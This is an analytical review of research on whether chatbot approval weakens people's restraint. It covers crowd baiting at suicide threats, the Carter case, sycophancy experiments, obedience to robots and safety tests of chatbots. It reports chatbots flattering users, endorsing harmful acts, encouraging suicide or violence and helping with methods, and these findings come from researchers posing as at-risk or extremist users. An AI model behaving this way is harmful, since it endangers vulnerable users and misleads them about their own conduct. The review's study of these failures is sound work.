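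A 1979 experiment by Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing supports this view. They dressed women either in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan or in nurses' uniforms, and let them choose the strength of electric shocks for a stranger. Anonymity made the women dressed as nurses choose milder shocks, which a general loss of restraint cannot easily explain. Postmes and Spears reviewed 60 studies in 1998 and found little support for deindividuation. People in anonymous groups mostly conformed to whatever norm the situation suggested. Even the Halloween result may fit this pattern, since children in a group could see whether the others took extra sweets.

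If anonymity alone weakens restraint, a crowd doesn't have to approve of anything to make its members act. But if Reicher and his colleagues are right, the crowd gives its members permission by showing them what people like them do. A chatbot might do the same by speaking for a group the user belongs to. A user who just feels anonymous at the keyboard, however, might become more candid without becoming more likely to act.

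### Crowds at threatened suicides

Onlookers sometimes urge on or taunt a person who is threatening suicide, which psychologists call baiting. Leon Mann published the first systematic study in 1981. He searched the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* for 1964 to 1979 and found 21 cases in which a crowd had watched such a threat. The crowd baited the person in 10 of them. Baiting was more common after six in the evening, as deindividuation would predict, because darkness hides people's faces. It was also more common when the crowd stood within 120 feet of the person, even though Mann had expected distance to make cruelty easier. Crowd size had no statistically reliable effect, although later textbooks often report that it did.

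In 2019 Smith, Dzik and Fornicola repeated the study with English-language newspapers from 1848 to 2016. They and two assistants read 24,656 stories and found 152 cases, with baiting in 78 (51%). They did not replicate any of the patterns Mann had found. Baiting was more common when the episode lasted longer or blocked roads and footpaths, and some onlookers complained that they were late for work or had lost their lunch hour. Frustration therefore seems a better explanation than anonymity. In 34 of the cases, members of the crowd tried to help.

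Smith, Dzik and Fornicola also checked whether the person carried out the threat. Of the 78 people whom the crowd baited, 27 (35%) did, compared with 32 of the other 74 (43%). A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The figures are compatible with baiting

 lowering the rate by about 24 percentage points or raising it by about 7, or with any effect in between, so they are evidence against a very large harmful effect but don't rule out a serious one.

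They leave room for more than that, because the people whom crowds baited may already have differed from the rest. Someone who hesitates for hours gives a crowd more time to grow impatient. If hesitant people are also less likely to carry out the threat, baiting will appear harmless or even protective, even when it increases the risk. Suppose that, without baiting, 25% of the hesitant people and 43% of the others would have died. Baiting could then raise the rate among the hesitant by 10 points and still produce the figures in the newspapers.

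Baiting may also have opposite effects on different people. Smith, Dzik and Fornicola found several people who said they wanted to please the crowd and others who held back to spite it. These reactions would partly cancel out in an average. *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?* found a similar split, with same-sex peers making boys take more risks and girls fewer, and no overall effect.

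Newspaper reports also rarely establish whether the person heard the taunts, or what police officers and relatives were saying at the time. Editors choose which cases to print, and some limit their coverage because reports of suicide can lead to further deaths. The same records showed no benefit from onlookers' attempts to help. Of the people they tried to help, 44% carried out the threat, compared with 37% of the rest. Few would conclude from this that kindness makes no difference, and the evidence on baiting is similarly limited because it comes from the same source.

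Evidence from online audiences adds little on this point. *Suicide baiting in the internet era* (Phillips and Mann, 2019) examined 26 cases from 2001 to 2017 in which people threatened suicide in front of a webcam. Viewers baited the person in 11 cases, and someone tried to help in 88% of cases. All but two people (92%) carried out the threat. Even if both of those two had been among the 15 whom nobody baited, chance alone would produce such a split about one time in three. The study therefore could not have shown that baiting increased deaths, however harmful it was.

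The online cases are more useful for comparing audiences. In *Factors Associated with Assistance and Baiting in Response to Threat of Suicide*, Phillips, Thakral and Mann examined 175 posts from June and July 2023 by people who described themselves as suicidal on a Reddit forum for sad and depressed people. Other users offered help in 158 cases and encouraged suicide in eight. Contributors were anonymous, yet baiting was far rarer than among the webcam audiences. That would fit the idea that people follow the norms of their group, but the webcam cases came from media reports, which probably favour the most shocking episodes, and moderators may have deleted some cruel replies from the forum before the researchers saw them. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts.

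### Encouragement from one trusted person

Friends have more personal influence than a crowd of strangers, at least over what people expect others to think. Montgomery, Barnum and Pogarsky (2025), in *Interpersonal influences on offending decisions*, asked 1,446 American adults to imagine being about to drive home drunk, or to punch a man who had threatened them in a bar. In the scenario, they announced the plan, and either a friend or a stranger approved ("Go for it! No one's going to judge you") or condemned it. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that people close to them would lose respect for them if they went ahead.

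For drunk driving, the average rating was 1.33 points lower after a friend approved than after a friend disapproved. When the speaker was a stranger, the gap was 0.49 points. The results for the punch were similar. Other participants heard from a friend or a stranger that the police were likely or unlikely to catch them, and friends had no more influence than strangers on that question. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that friends have special influence over expected disapproval because they are the people who would disapprove. However, the experiment measured expectations about an imaginary act. Like Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it also had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from disapproval raising the ratings.

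The best-known legal case about encouragement from one trusted person is *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Conrad Roy, who was 18 and had attempted suicide before, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. He and his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, who was 17, communicated mostly by text message and phone. Carter had earlier urged him to get help, but in the days before his death she encouraged him to kill himself. She answered his worries about what it would do to his family and reproached him when he delayed. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to resume and did not call for help.

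In 2016 the Supreme Judicial Court, the highest court in Massachusetts, allowed prosecutors to try Carter for involuntary manslaughter. It held that words alone could be enough if they pressured a vulnerable person so strongly that they overcame the person's will. It distinguished this from supporting a mature, terminally ill adult who has decided to die. A judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter in 2017, and the Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction in 2019.

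The judge based his finding of causation on the final call, not on the many messages before it. He reasoned that Roy had caused his own danger until he broke off the attempt, which ended what the judge called the chain of "self-causation". Carter's instruction then led him to resume. The judge also held that Carter had a duty to try to save Roy because she had helped put him in danger. Nobody had recorded the call, so the main evidence of what she said was a message she sent to a friend two months later. Her lawyers argued that this was too little to convict her, but the Supreme Judicial Court found that other evidence, including telephone records, supported the message.

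The decision therefore supports a general claim about approval less than it may seem to. Carter went beyond permission to encouragement, and then gave the instruction the judge relied on. Roy had stopped, so at that moment his restraint was stronger than his motive, and he acted again after she spoke. This is better evidence than a newspaper count because it concerns the same person minutes apart, but it cannot show what he would have done if she had said nothing. The court had to decide whether Carter had caused Roy's death, and it did not estimate how often such words change what people do.

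Even so, Carter's messages resemble a chatbot's more closely than a crowd's taunts do. She wrote to Roy privately and repeatedly, knew his history and could answer each new doubt. A crowd usually knows nothing about the person and cannot respond to his reasons. It may also include people who object. Seven of the eight people on the Reddit forum who were encouraged to die were also offered help, whereas nobody else was on the telephone with Roy to contradict Carter. A chatbot's user often has nobody to contradict it either. Since dissent restrained both Milgram's participants and the drivers with cautious friends, having nobody to object may matter as much as the approval itself.

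The resemblance is limited because Carter could start a conversation whenever she liked, reproach Roy or withdraw her affection. A chatbot mostly waits for the user to write, and a user who ignores it doesn't risk losing a girlfriend. If friends influence people mainly because people want to keep their respect, a chatbot should have less influence over someone who treats it as a tool than over someone who thinks of it as a companion.

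## How often do chatbots approve of harmful plans, and what does their approval change?

Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots approve of users' actions, which partly determines how much harm that approval could do. They sent 11,587 prompts to 11 language models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven from the downloadable Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. They then used another language model to classify whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The action endorsement rate is the share of approvals among the replies that did either.

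On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. Cheng and colleagues present the 48% as a difference from the human rate, so they probably mean percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. If they mean a relative increase, the models' rate was about 58%.

The second set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 disputes in which the voters had condemned the poster, and the models approved of the poster's actions 51% of the time. The human approval rate was zero because of this selection. An individual friend would sometimes have disagreed with the voters, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend is probably smaller than 51 points.

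The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception, self-harm and damage to relationships. In one, the user considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The approval rate of nearly half counts only replies that took an explicit side. A typical model took a side in only about 1,430 replies to the harmful statements. If each model answered all 6,560 statements, a typical one explicitly approved of roughly one in ten. The true rate of permission could be higher, since people often take a neutral reply as approval. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

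### Approval compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum. The researchers had chosen disputes in which voters condemned the person asking but GPT-4o approved. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct, then wrote a message to the other person. On seven-point scales, those who read approval rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than those who read disapproval, and 1.45 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

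In another experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. People who used it felt 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than people who used the disapproving version. The smaller effects may mean that people hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about imaginary ones, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

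Approval also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages. Half did so after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval. A warmer tone did not change the effect on people's judgements, nor, in a companion experiment, did the belief that a person had written the reply. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so they may have influenced people partly by leaving out a reason for doubt.

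These experiments concern things people had already done. They show that people feel less need to make up for an act after a chatbot approves of it, but not that approval makes them more likely to do such things. A man who feels justified in having sent an angry message might well send another, but nobody tracked what the participants did afterward.

Every participant also got either approval or disapproval, so disapproval may account for some or all of these differences. In the experiment on real conflicts, people's average rating of how right they were was roughly 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval, but there was no comparison group of people who had talked to no one.

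### A comparison with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included the missing comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to contribute to a common fund. Most of the tasks paid real money. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount sent.

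Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending little or a lot. They then decided either immediately or after discussing the choice with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions that imitated an ordinary consumer product. In some conversations, it also had an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

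The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that did than one that did not. It also agreed with and flattered participants more often than it contradicted or criticised them. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their original leaning than people who talked to nobody.

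Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by comparing people who leaned towards a high choice, such as sending a lot of money, with those who leaned towards a low one. If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap between the two groups should grow. The table shows the changes relative to people who had no conversation, in standard deviations of the choices made in each task.

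| Change in final choice | After the ordinary chatbot | After the more sycophantic one |
|---|---|---|
| People leaning towards a high choice | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| People leaning towards a low choice | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The 0.216 change in the gap is the first row minus the second, so each group moved by only about half that amount. Without a conversation, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. The more sycophantic version, which supported the participant's leaning in 77% of its arguments, had no reliable effect either way.

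The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically reliable in only ten, even by a lenient standard. Moral choices showed no reliable difference from the rest. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% instead expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards keeping the money has probably thought of the reasons for keeping it, so one argument against it may influence them more than several for it. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. The balance of arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

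Conlon and Schwardmann ruled out the possibility that people distrusted the flattery and reacted against it. That reaction should have made the more sycophantic version move people further from their leaning, but it moved them less. They also ruled out extra time to think, because the effect depended on what the chatbot said and was no larger in tasks where people took longer.

### Why the two results are compatible

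Both teams found that more approval leaves people closer to their original position. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between the two groups was about 0.18 standard deviations wider after the more sycophantic chatbot than after the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people felt more in the right after approval than after disapproval. The studies appear to conflict because only Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot.

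The kind of decision probably matters as well. In a financial decision, a chatbot can contribute useful facts about tax or probability. In a quarrel, it has heard only one side, and the most useful thing it could add is often the other person's view, which the approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' study tended to omit. An ordinary chatbot could therefore steer people away from a bad investment but still reinforce a grudge. Nobody has yet tested this in an experiment on real conflicts that includes a control group with no conversation.

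The findings on what users want can be reconciled in a similar way if people like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues' participants were about 13% more willing to return to the approving chatbot than to one that told them they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already agreed with them most of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as one-sided as the average.

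This result is good evidence that chatbots don't generally push people towards whatever they already want to do, but it is weaker evidence about permission. Most of the tasks, like the balloon game, gave participants nothing to feel guilty about, so approval had no guilt to relieve. The tasks that came closest to a temptation let people keep money from a stranger or hide information from another player for profit, but the stakes were a few dollars.

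An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 1,000 people are considering a harmful act, and a chatbot talks 20 out of it and five others into it. The number of harmful acts falls by 15, but five people have acted because of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more certain that they had made the right choice after talking to a chatbot. Extra certainty is welcome when the advice is good, but someone held back only by doubt might be safer without it.

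Neither team tested serious harm, selected people in a mental-health crisis, or followed anyone through months of conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that approval affected many kinds of people, but their participants were ordinary adults discussing everyday conflicts. The longest conversations in either project lasted eight rounds or a few minutes, too short for a user to come to depend on the chatbot.

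### Can a chatbot make an act seem less wrong?

One small experiment followed people for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act itself in four cases and neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs, in the other four.

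The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change people's ratings. It brought up excuses and mitigating circumstances for acts a person had rated above 5, and stressed the harm of acts they had rated below 5. Among the 47 people who completed a follow-up, the average rating for acts the chatbot defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and was 6.81 two weeks later. The average for acts it condemned rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people had rated any of those acts below 5.

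If a chatbot can make an act seem less wrong, it might also weaken the restraint of someone tempted to commit it. But this chatbot always argued against the participant's first opinion, so the experiment tested persuasion, not approval. The participants were also judging strangers, and they did not reliably favour lighter punishment for the acts the chatbot had defended.

The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. To check for this drift, Teng and colleagues looked separately at high and low ratings of the acts that participants had not discussed. These hardly changed during the session, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had fallen too, so some of the apparently lasting leniency may be drift.

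Thinking about an act for five minutes may make people's opinions less extreme, whichever side the chatbot takes, and this could explain even the immediate effect. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that discussed the same acts without taking a side, or one that sometimes pushed ratings away from the middle.

### Users who voice violent or suicidal intent

Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that encourage people who are planning serious harm, so they test chatbots by posing as such people or by having a language model play them. These tests measure how often chatbots approve, but cannot show what a real user would do next.

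Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. The chatbots were ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Meta AI, the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and Arya, from the fringe social network Gab. Analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some were only curious, some already held extreme views, and some wanted to act on them.

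Dukić and his colleagues distinguished uncritical validation, in which a chatbot accepts the user's view without challenge, from active encouragement, in which it reinforces extremist ideas or urges the user to go further. This is close to the difference between permission and encouragement. Of 1,800 replies, 19.4% were mainly uncritical validation and 9.1% were mainly active encouragement. Just over half challenged or tried to redirect the user.

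Those averages make mainstream chatbots look worse than they were. Dukić and colleagues rated 162 of Arya's 180 replies as high-risk, compared with about one in 30 from the other nine chatbots. Among the mainstream products, the companions were riskier than the general-purpose chatbots, and only Claude consistently calmed conversations down. Replies grew riskier as a conversation went on, and the chatbots were no more careful when the user was closer to acting.

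Sympathy was a poor sign of approval. About 30% of the shorter replies that challenged users also acknowledged their feelings, compared with only 4% of the encouraging replies. A chatbot can therefore call a user's anger understandable and still oppose his plan, although some users may remember only the sympathy.

The most detailed recent test involving suicide is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), by Liao, Lim and colleagues, who work mainly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They had a language model play six suicidal people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns with publicly available chatbots. In half of the conversations the person had an explicit suicide plan, and in the rest they had suicidal thoughts but no plan. The results describe the chatbots as they were between May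 and July 2026.

Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours. Some were forms of approval, such as validating harmful beliefs or presenting suicide as normal or admirable. Others included encouraging the user to act, giving practical help with methods, and shaming the user. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances of any of these behaviours. Character.AI appears three times because the researchers tested three of its characters.

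| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two best performers gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations, though usually only a few. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were more careful when the user had an explicit plan. Grok was worse, with at least five harmful instances in every conversation where the user had a plan, compared with 65% of those without one. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations overall, so its failures cannot all be due to missing the signs.

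When the user had a plan, the companion apps validated harmful beliefs, encouraged action and gave practical help more often. They validated harmful beliefs an average of 2.7 times per conversation when there was a plan, compared with 1.9 times when there wasn't. They rarely described methods without also glorifying or normalising suicide. If a real person died after such a conversation, it would be very hard to tell whether the approval or the practical help had mattered more.

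The percentages in the table combine all nine behaviours, so they are not rates of approval. A single model, made by the same company as GPT-5.5, labelled the replies. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not the labels given to individual replies. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge might favour some companies' models, though the differences between the best and worst products are probably too large for this to explain.

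Real conversations may also go differently from simulated ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases where users voiced violent thoughts. This figure again counts approval and help together.

Many of the best-known tests of violent requests measure only whether chatbots give practical help. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test run with CNN in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Google and OpenAI responded by pointing to newer models with better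 safeguards. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* described a test by Tech Against Terrorism that three in five models failed.

A chatbot can fail such a test without approving of anything, by answering a question about a building, for example. It could also refuse every question about weapons while agreeing that the user's enemies deserve to suffer. Sometimes a chatbot both helps and approves, as when DeepSeek wished a would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!" in an exchange described in CCDH's *Killer Apps*.

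Another kind of test measures whether a model will argue for harm when told to. In August 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI found that even the most cautious model it tested tried to persuade people to do plainly harmful things in about a quarter of cases. Its update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so, while Google's Gemini had become worse. These tests measure only encouragement on request, and a model that refuses to argue for violence might still agree with a user who has already made the argument.

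The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has designed a test aimed more directly at approval. The foundation gave 11 chatbots conversations in which users sought information or voiced grievances, and people judged whether the replies made the user's views more extreme. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, said the judges disagreed about where harm begins, so a chatbot failed a conversation only if most of them failed it. Such disagreement is hard to avoid because agreeing that someone has been wronged is less clearly dangerous than giving him instructions for a weapon, and may be harmless or even correct.

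## Does approval from a machine count for more than approval from a person?

How much a chatbot's approval matters depends on how often it approves and whether people give its approval the same weight as a person's. Users might discount it because a machine has no information about their lives, or give it extra weight because they think a machine is impartial. Researchers have tested this by having machines and people give the same orders or advice.

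Most of these experiments concern orders. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) put a robot in the place of Milgram's experimenter. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier and colleagues, 2013) had a robot in Canada tell people to keep renaming computer files, and *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) repeated that experiment in Poland. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring and colleagues, 2021) used robots as coaches. *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) had an animated character on a screen give embarrassing instructions.

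Three other experiments come closer to testing permission. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021), a robot urged people on in the balloon game. Leib and colleagues' die-rolling experiment compared an AI's advice with a person's. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with imagined disputes, changing only the label on the reply.

| Experiment | Task | Who spoke | Sample | Result |
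|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving electric shocks, up to 150 volts | A professor or a robot | 40 | 90% pressed all ten switches for each |
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files | A person or a small humanoid robot | – | 86% obeyed the person, 46% the robot |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | A person or a humanoid robot | – | 75% obeyed the person, 63% the robot |
| Haring and colleagues | Searching radar images | A human coach or one of several robots | 60 civilians, then 91 air force cadets | After first asking to stop, people went on for 22 and 28 minutes with a human coach, and for 8 to 11 with robots |
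| Schneeberger and colleagues | 18 stressful or embarrassing tasks | A woman or an animated woman, by video | 60 women | About 45% did all 18, with no difference between the two |
| Hanoch and colleagues | Pumping up a balloon for money | An encouraging robot, a silent robot or nobody | 179 students | Encouragement raised pumps about 1.2 times; no human encourager |
| Leib and colleagues | Reporting a private die roll for money | A person, an AI or nobody | 1,817 | Advice to lie had the same effect from either |
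| Cheng and colleagues | Judging one's own conduct in an imagined dispute | The same reply, labelled as a person's or an AI's | 801 | The label made no reliable difference |

### Orders from robots

The shock experiment found equal obedience to the professor and the robot, but it could have missed a real difference. Two of the 20 people in each group refused to finish. According to Science in Poland, a news service, those under the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and those under the robot both stopped at the eighth. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 21 percentage points in either direction. The session also ended at 150 volts, where nearly everyone in the Polish experiments obeys whoever is in charge, so obedience to the professor could hardly have been higher. At higher voltages, participants might have stopped obeying the robot sooner than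 the professor.

The file-renaming task was more likely to reveal a difference between the person and the robot. Participants changed file extensions by hand for up to 80 minutes, in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. When they tried to stop, the person or the robot used prods modelled on Milgram's. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that significantly more participants obeyed the person, who wore a lab coat (86%), than the robot (46%). World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) reports that people argued with the robot, offered it compromises and pointed out that they were free to leave, and that many then carried on. Some did so even though they thought the robot might be broken.

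Maj and his colleagues found a smaller gap in obedience, of 12 points. But their participants also did less work for the robot. SWPS University reports that they renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 when a person supervised them.

Haring and her colleagues found the largest gap. Their participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurred radar images until they felt ready for a test that did not exist. Each time they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, up to four times, finally calling it "absolutely essential". The researchers measured the time between the first request to stop and the fifth. A robot about six feet tall did no better than a modified robot vacuum cleaner, and military cadets complied with robots about as much as civilians did.

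One woman played the human coach in each of the two studies, so some of the gap may reflect her in particular rather than people in general. Several participants complained that the coach's feedback did not help them, and the researchers suspect that people forgive this less readily in a machine. Nobody practised without a coach, so it is unclear how much of the 8 to 11 minutes was due to the robots.

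Schneeberger and her colleagues found no such gap. They asked participants to think of rhymes, then to imitate a monkey, throw a cup on the floor and finally pocket a pen on the way out. They also describe an experiment by Menne in which 77% of people carried out eight embarrassing tasks for a person and 76% did so for a robot. But with 30 women in each group, Schneeberger's team could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

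A sense of obligation might explain why human experimenters did better than the robot at keeping participants at a boring task. Schneeberger and her colleagues report that participants in the file-renaming studies felt committed to the human experimenter but not to the robot. Walking out on a person is awkward, as many of Milgram's participants seem to have felt, but leaving a robot offends nobody. Obligation would matter more in a long, dull session, where participants can leave at any minute, than in an embarrassing task that is soon over. This explanation fits the shock experiment less well, because refusing a professor should have been awkward there too.

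Another difficulty is that a robot in a laboratory represents the researchers who put it there. Cormier and his colleagues suggested that some participants may have treated a person as the real authority behind the robot. If so, these experiments partly measure obedience to researchers. In a 2018 experiment by Agrawal and Williams, a robot guarded a building's exit, and about 60% of people followed its directions although nobody had told them it had any authority. But they too may have assumed that somebody responsible had put it there. A chatbot's users may make a similar assumption about the company that runs it.

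The machine's appearance seems to matter little. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared several robots in the file-renaming task. Obedience was 38% for a disc-shaped robot, 46% for a small humanoid and 50% for a machine that resembled a computer server, but these differences were too small to be reliable. The researchers suspect that obedience depends on how much authority people think the robot has.

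More authority does not always give a robot more influence. University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* reports an experiment where a humanoid robot tried to change people's answers to attention and memory questions. The robot persuaded them less when it controlled their rewards and penalties than when it presented itself as a helpful peer. A user who wants permission has to be convinced, since nobody is forcing him to act. A chatbot that sounds like a sympathetic friend may therefore be better at giving permission than one that sounds like an official.

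In nearly all of these experiments, people wanted to stop and someone told them to go on, whereas a tempted user wants to go ahead and hopes nobody will object. The finding that people obey a human more readily than a machine when told to do dull work may therefore tell us little about permission, especially if they obey because they are reluctant to disappoint the person giving the order.

### Encouragement from a robot

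Players in the balloon game at least had something to gain. Hanoch and colleagues' participants, mostly women studying psychology, pumped up 30 balloons either alone, beside a silent humanoid robot, or beside one that urged them on. The encouraging robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a player stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

Players with the encouraging robot pumped more and burst 38% more balloons than those who played alone. The silent robot had almost no effect. Hanoch and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that the mere presence of human peers increases risk-taking, although among adolescents that increase is small on average. The statistical test for the number of pumps probably overstates how certain the result is, because it assumes that players vary no more than chance would make them. The difference in earnings is more reliable evidence.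 Players with the encouraging robot earned about 20% more than those who played alone, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 50.

Encouragement may have worked by making players less cautious after a balloon burst. Players who were alone made about a fifth fewer pumps on the balloon after a burst than on the one before it, while encouraged players did not cut back. But players with the silent robot did not reliably cut back either, so the robot's words cannot be the whole explanation.

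The robot's success does not show that a robot can talk people into something that harms them, because extra pumps earned more money and so its advice was good. It also does not show that a robot is as persuasive as a person. In Wagemaker and colleagues' version of the game, recorded taunts from peers raised the average number of pumps by about 12%, compared with about 23% for the robot's encouragement. But the players and the remarks were different, so these figures do not show that robots are twice as persuasive.

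Hanoch and colleagues also describe experiments in which a group of robots all give the same wrong answer. These are based on an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often went along with a group that was plainly wrong. In one robot version, adults conformed to a group of people but not to a group of robots. In another, young children conformed to the robots but adults did not. Other researchers found that people did conform to robots, so it is still uncertain whether several machines that agree have an influence close to that of a human group.

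### Advice to lie

The die-rolling experiment is the best comparison of human and AI advice so far, because participants were tempted, nobody could catch them and some received no advice. Leib and colleagues first asked 367 people to write honest or dishonest advice for people who would roll the die. Those who wrote dishonest advice could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. The researchers trained the AI, GPT-J, on these texts and had it write its own. They discarded unclear or irrelevant texts from both sources, then picked 20 of each kind at random.

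Another 1,817 people rolled the die. They could earn 50p for every point they reported, but only one in ten was paid. The table gives the results for people who knew the advice could come from a person or an AI but didn't know which.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone were honest | 3.5 | 17% |
| None | 4.0 | 21% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.6 | 32% |
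| Dishonest, from a person | 4.6 | 39% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.0 | 22% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.9 | 19% |

Dishonest advice from the AI raised the average report by 0.61, and a person's advice raised it by almost exactly the same amount. The data are still compatible with a difference of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so a person's advice could have anywhere from half to one and a half times the effect of the AI's. People reported more sixes after a person's advice, but chance could easily produce that difference.

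It made no difference whether readers were told the source, and those who were not told guessed it correctly only 401 times out of 803, no better than chance. People found lying equally justifiable whether an AI or a person had recommended it. They assigned about 28% of the responsibility for their report to an AI adviser and 27% to a human one. If approval works by giving people an excuse, the AI apparently provided as good an excuse as a person did.

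Advice to be honest had no effect from either source, even though people who received no advice also lied, which left room for improvement. Someone tempted by the money can use permission to take it, but learns nothing new from a reminder to be honest. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment may have had more influence because its arguments addressed each person's particular decision, while advice to be honest about a die roll can do little more than appeal to principles people already know.

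The AI learned from the human advisers' texts, and the researchers removed weak advice from both the human and AI sets, so the two kinds of advice were unusually alike. A current chatbot might well be more persuasive than GPT-J, but that would be because of what it wrote, and would not show that people give more weight to advice because it comes from a machine.

### The same words under two labels

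Cheng and colleagues removed all differences in wording by using only AI-written replies and telling some participants that another person had written the one they read. As in the team's other experiments, each reply either approved or disapproved of the participant's conduct in a dispute.

On seven-point scales, approval left people feeling 1.53 points more in the right than disapproval did, and 1.03 points less willing to make amends. Neither effect changed reliably with whether the reply was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Yet when people thought an AI had written the same reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points lower, trusted the source's integrity 1.09 points less, and were less willing to return to that source.

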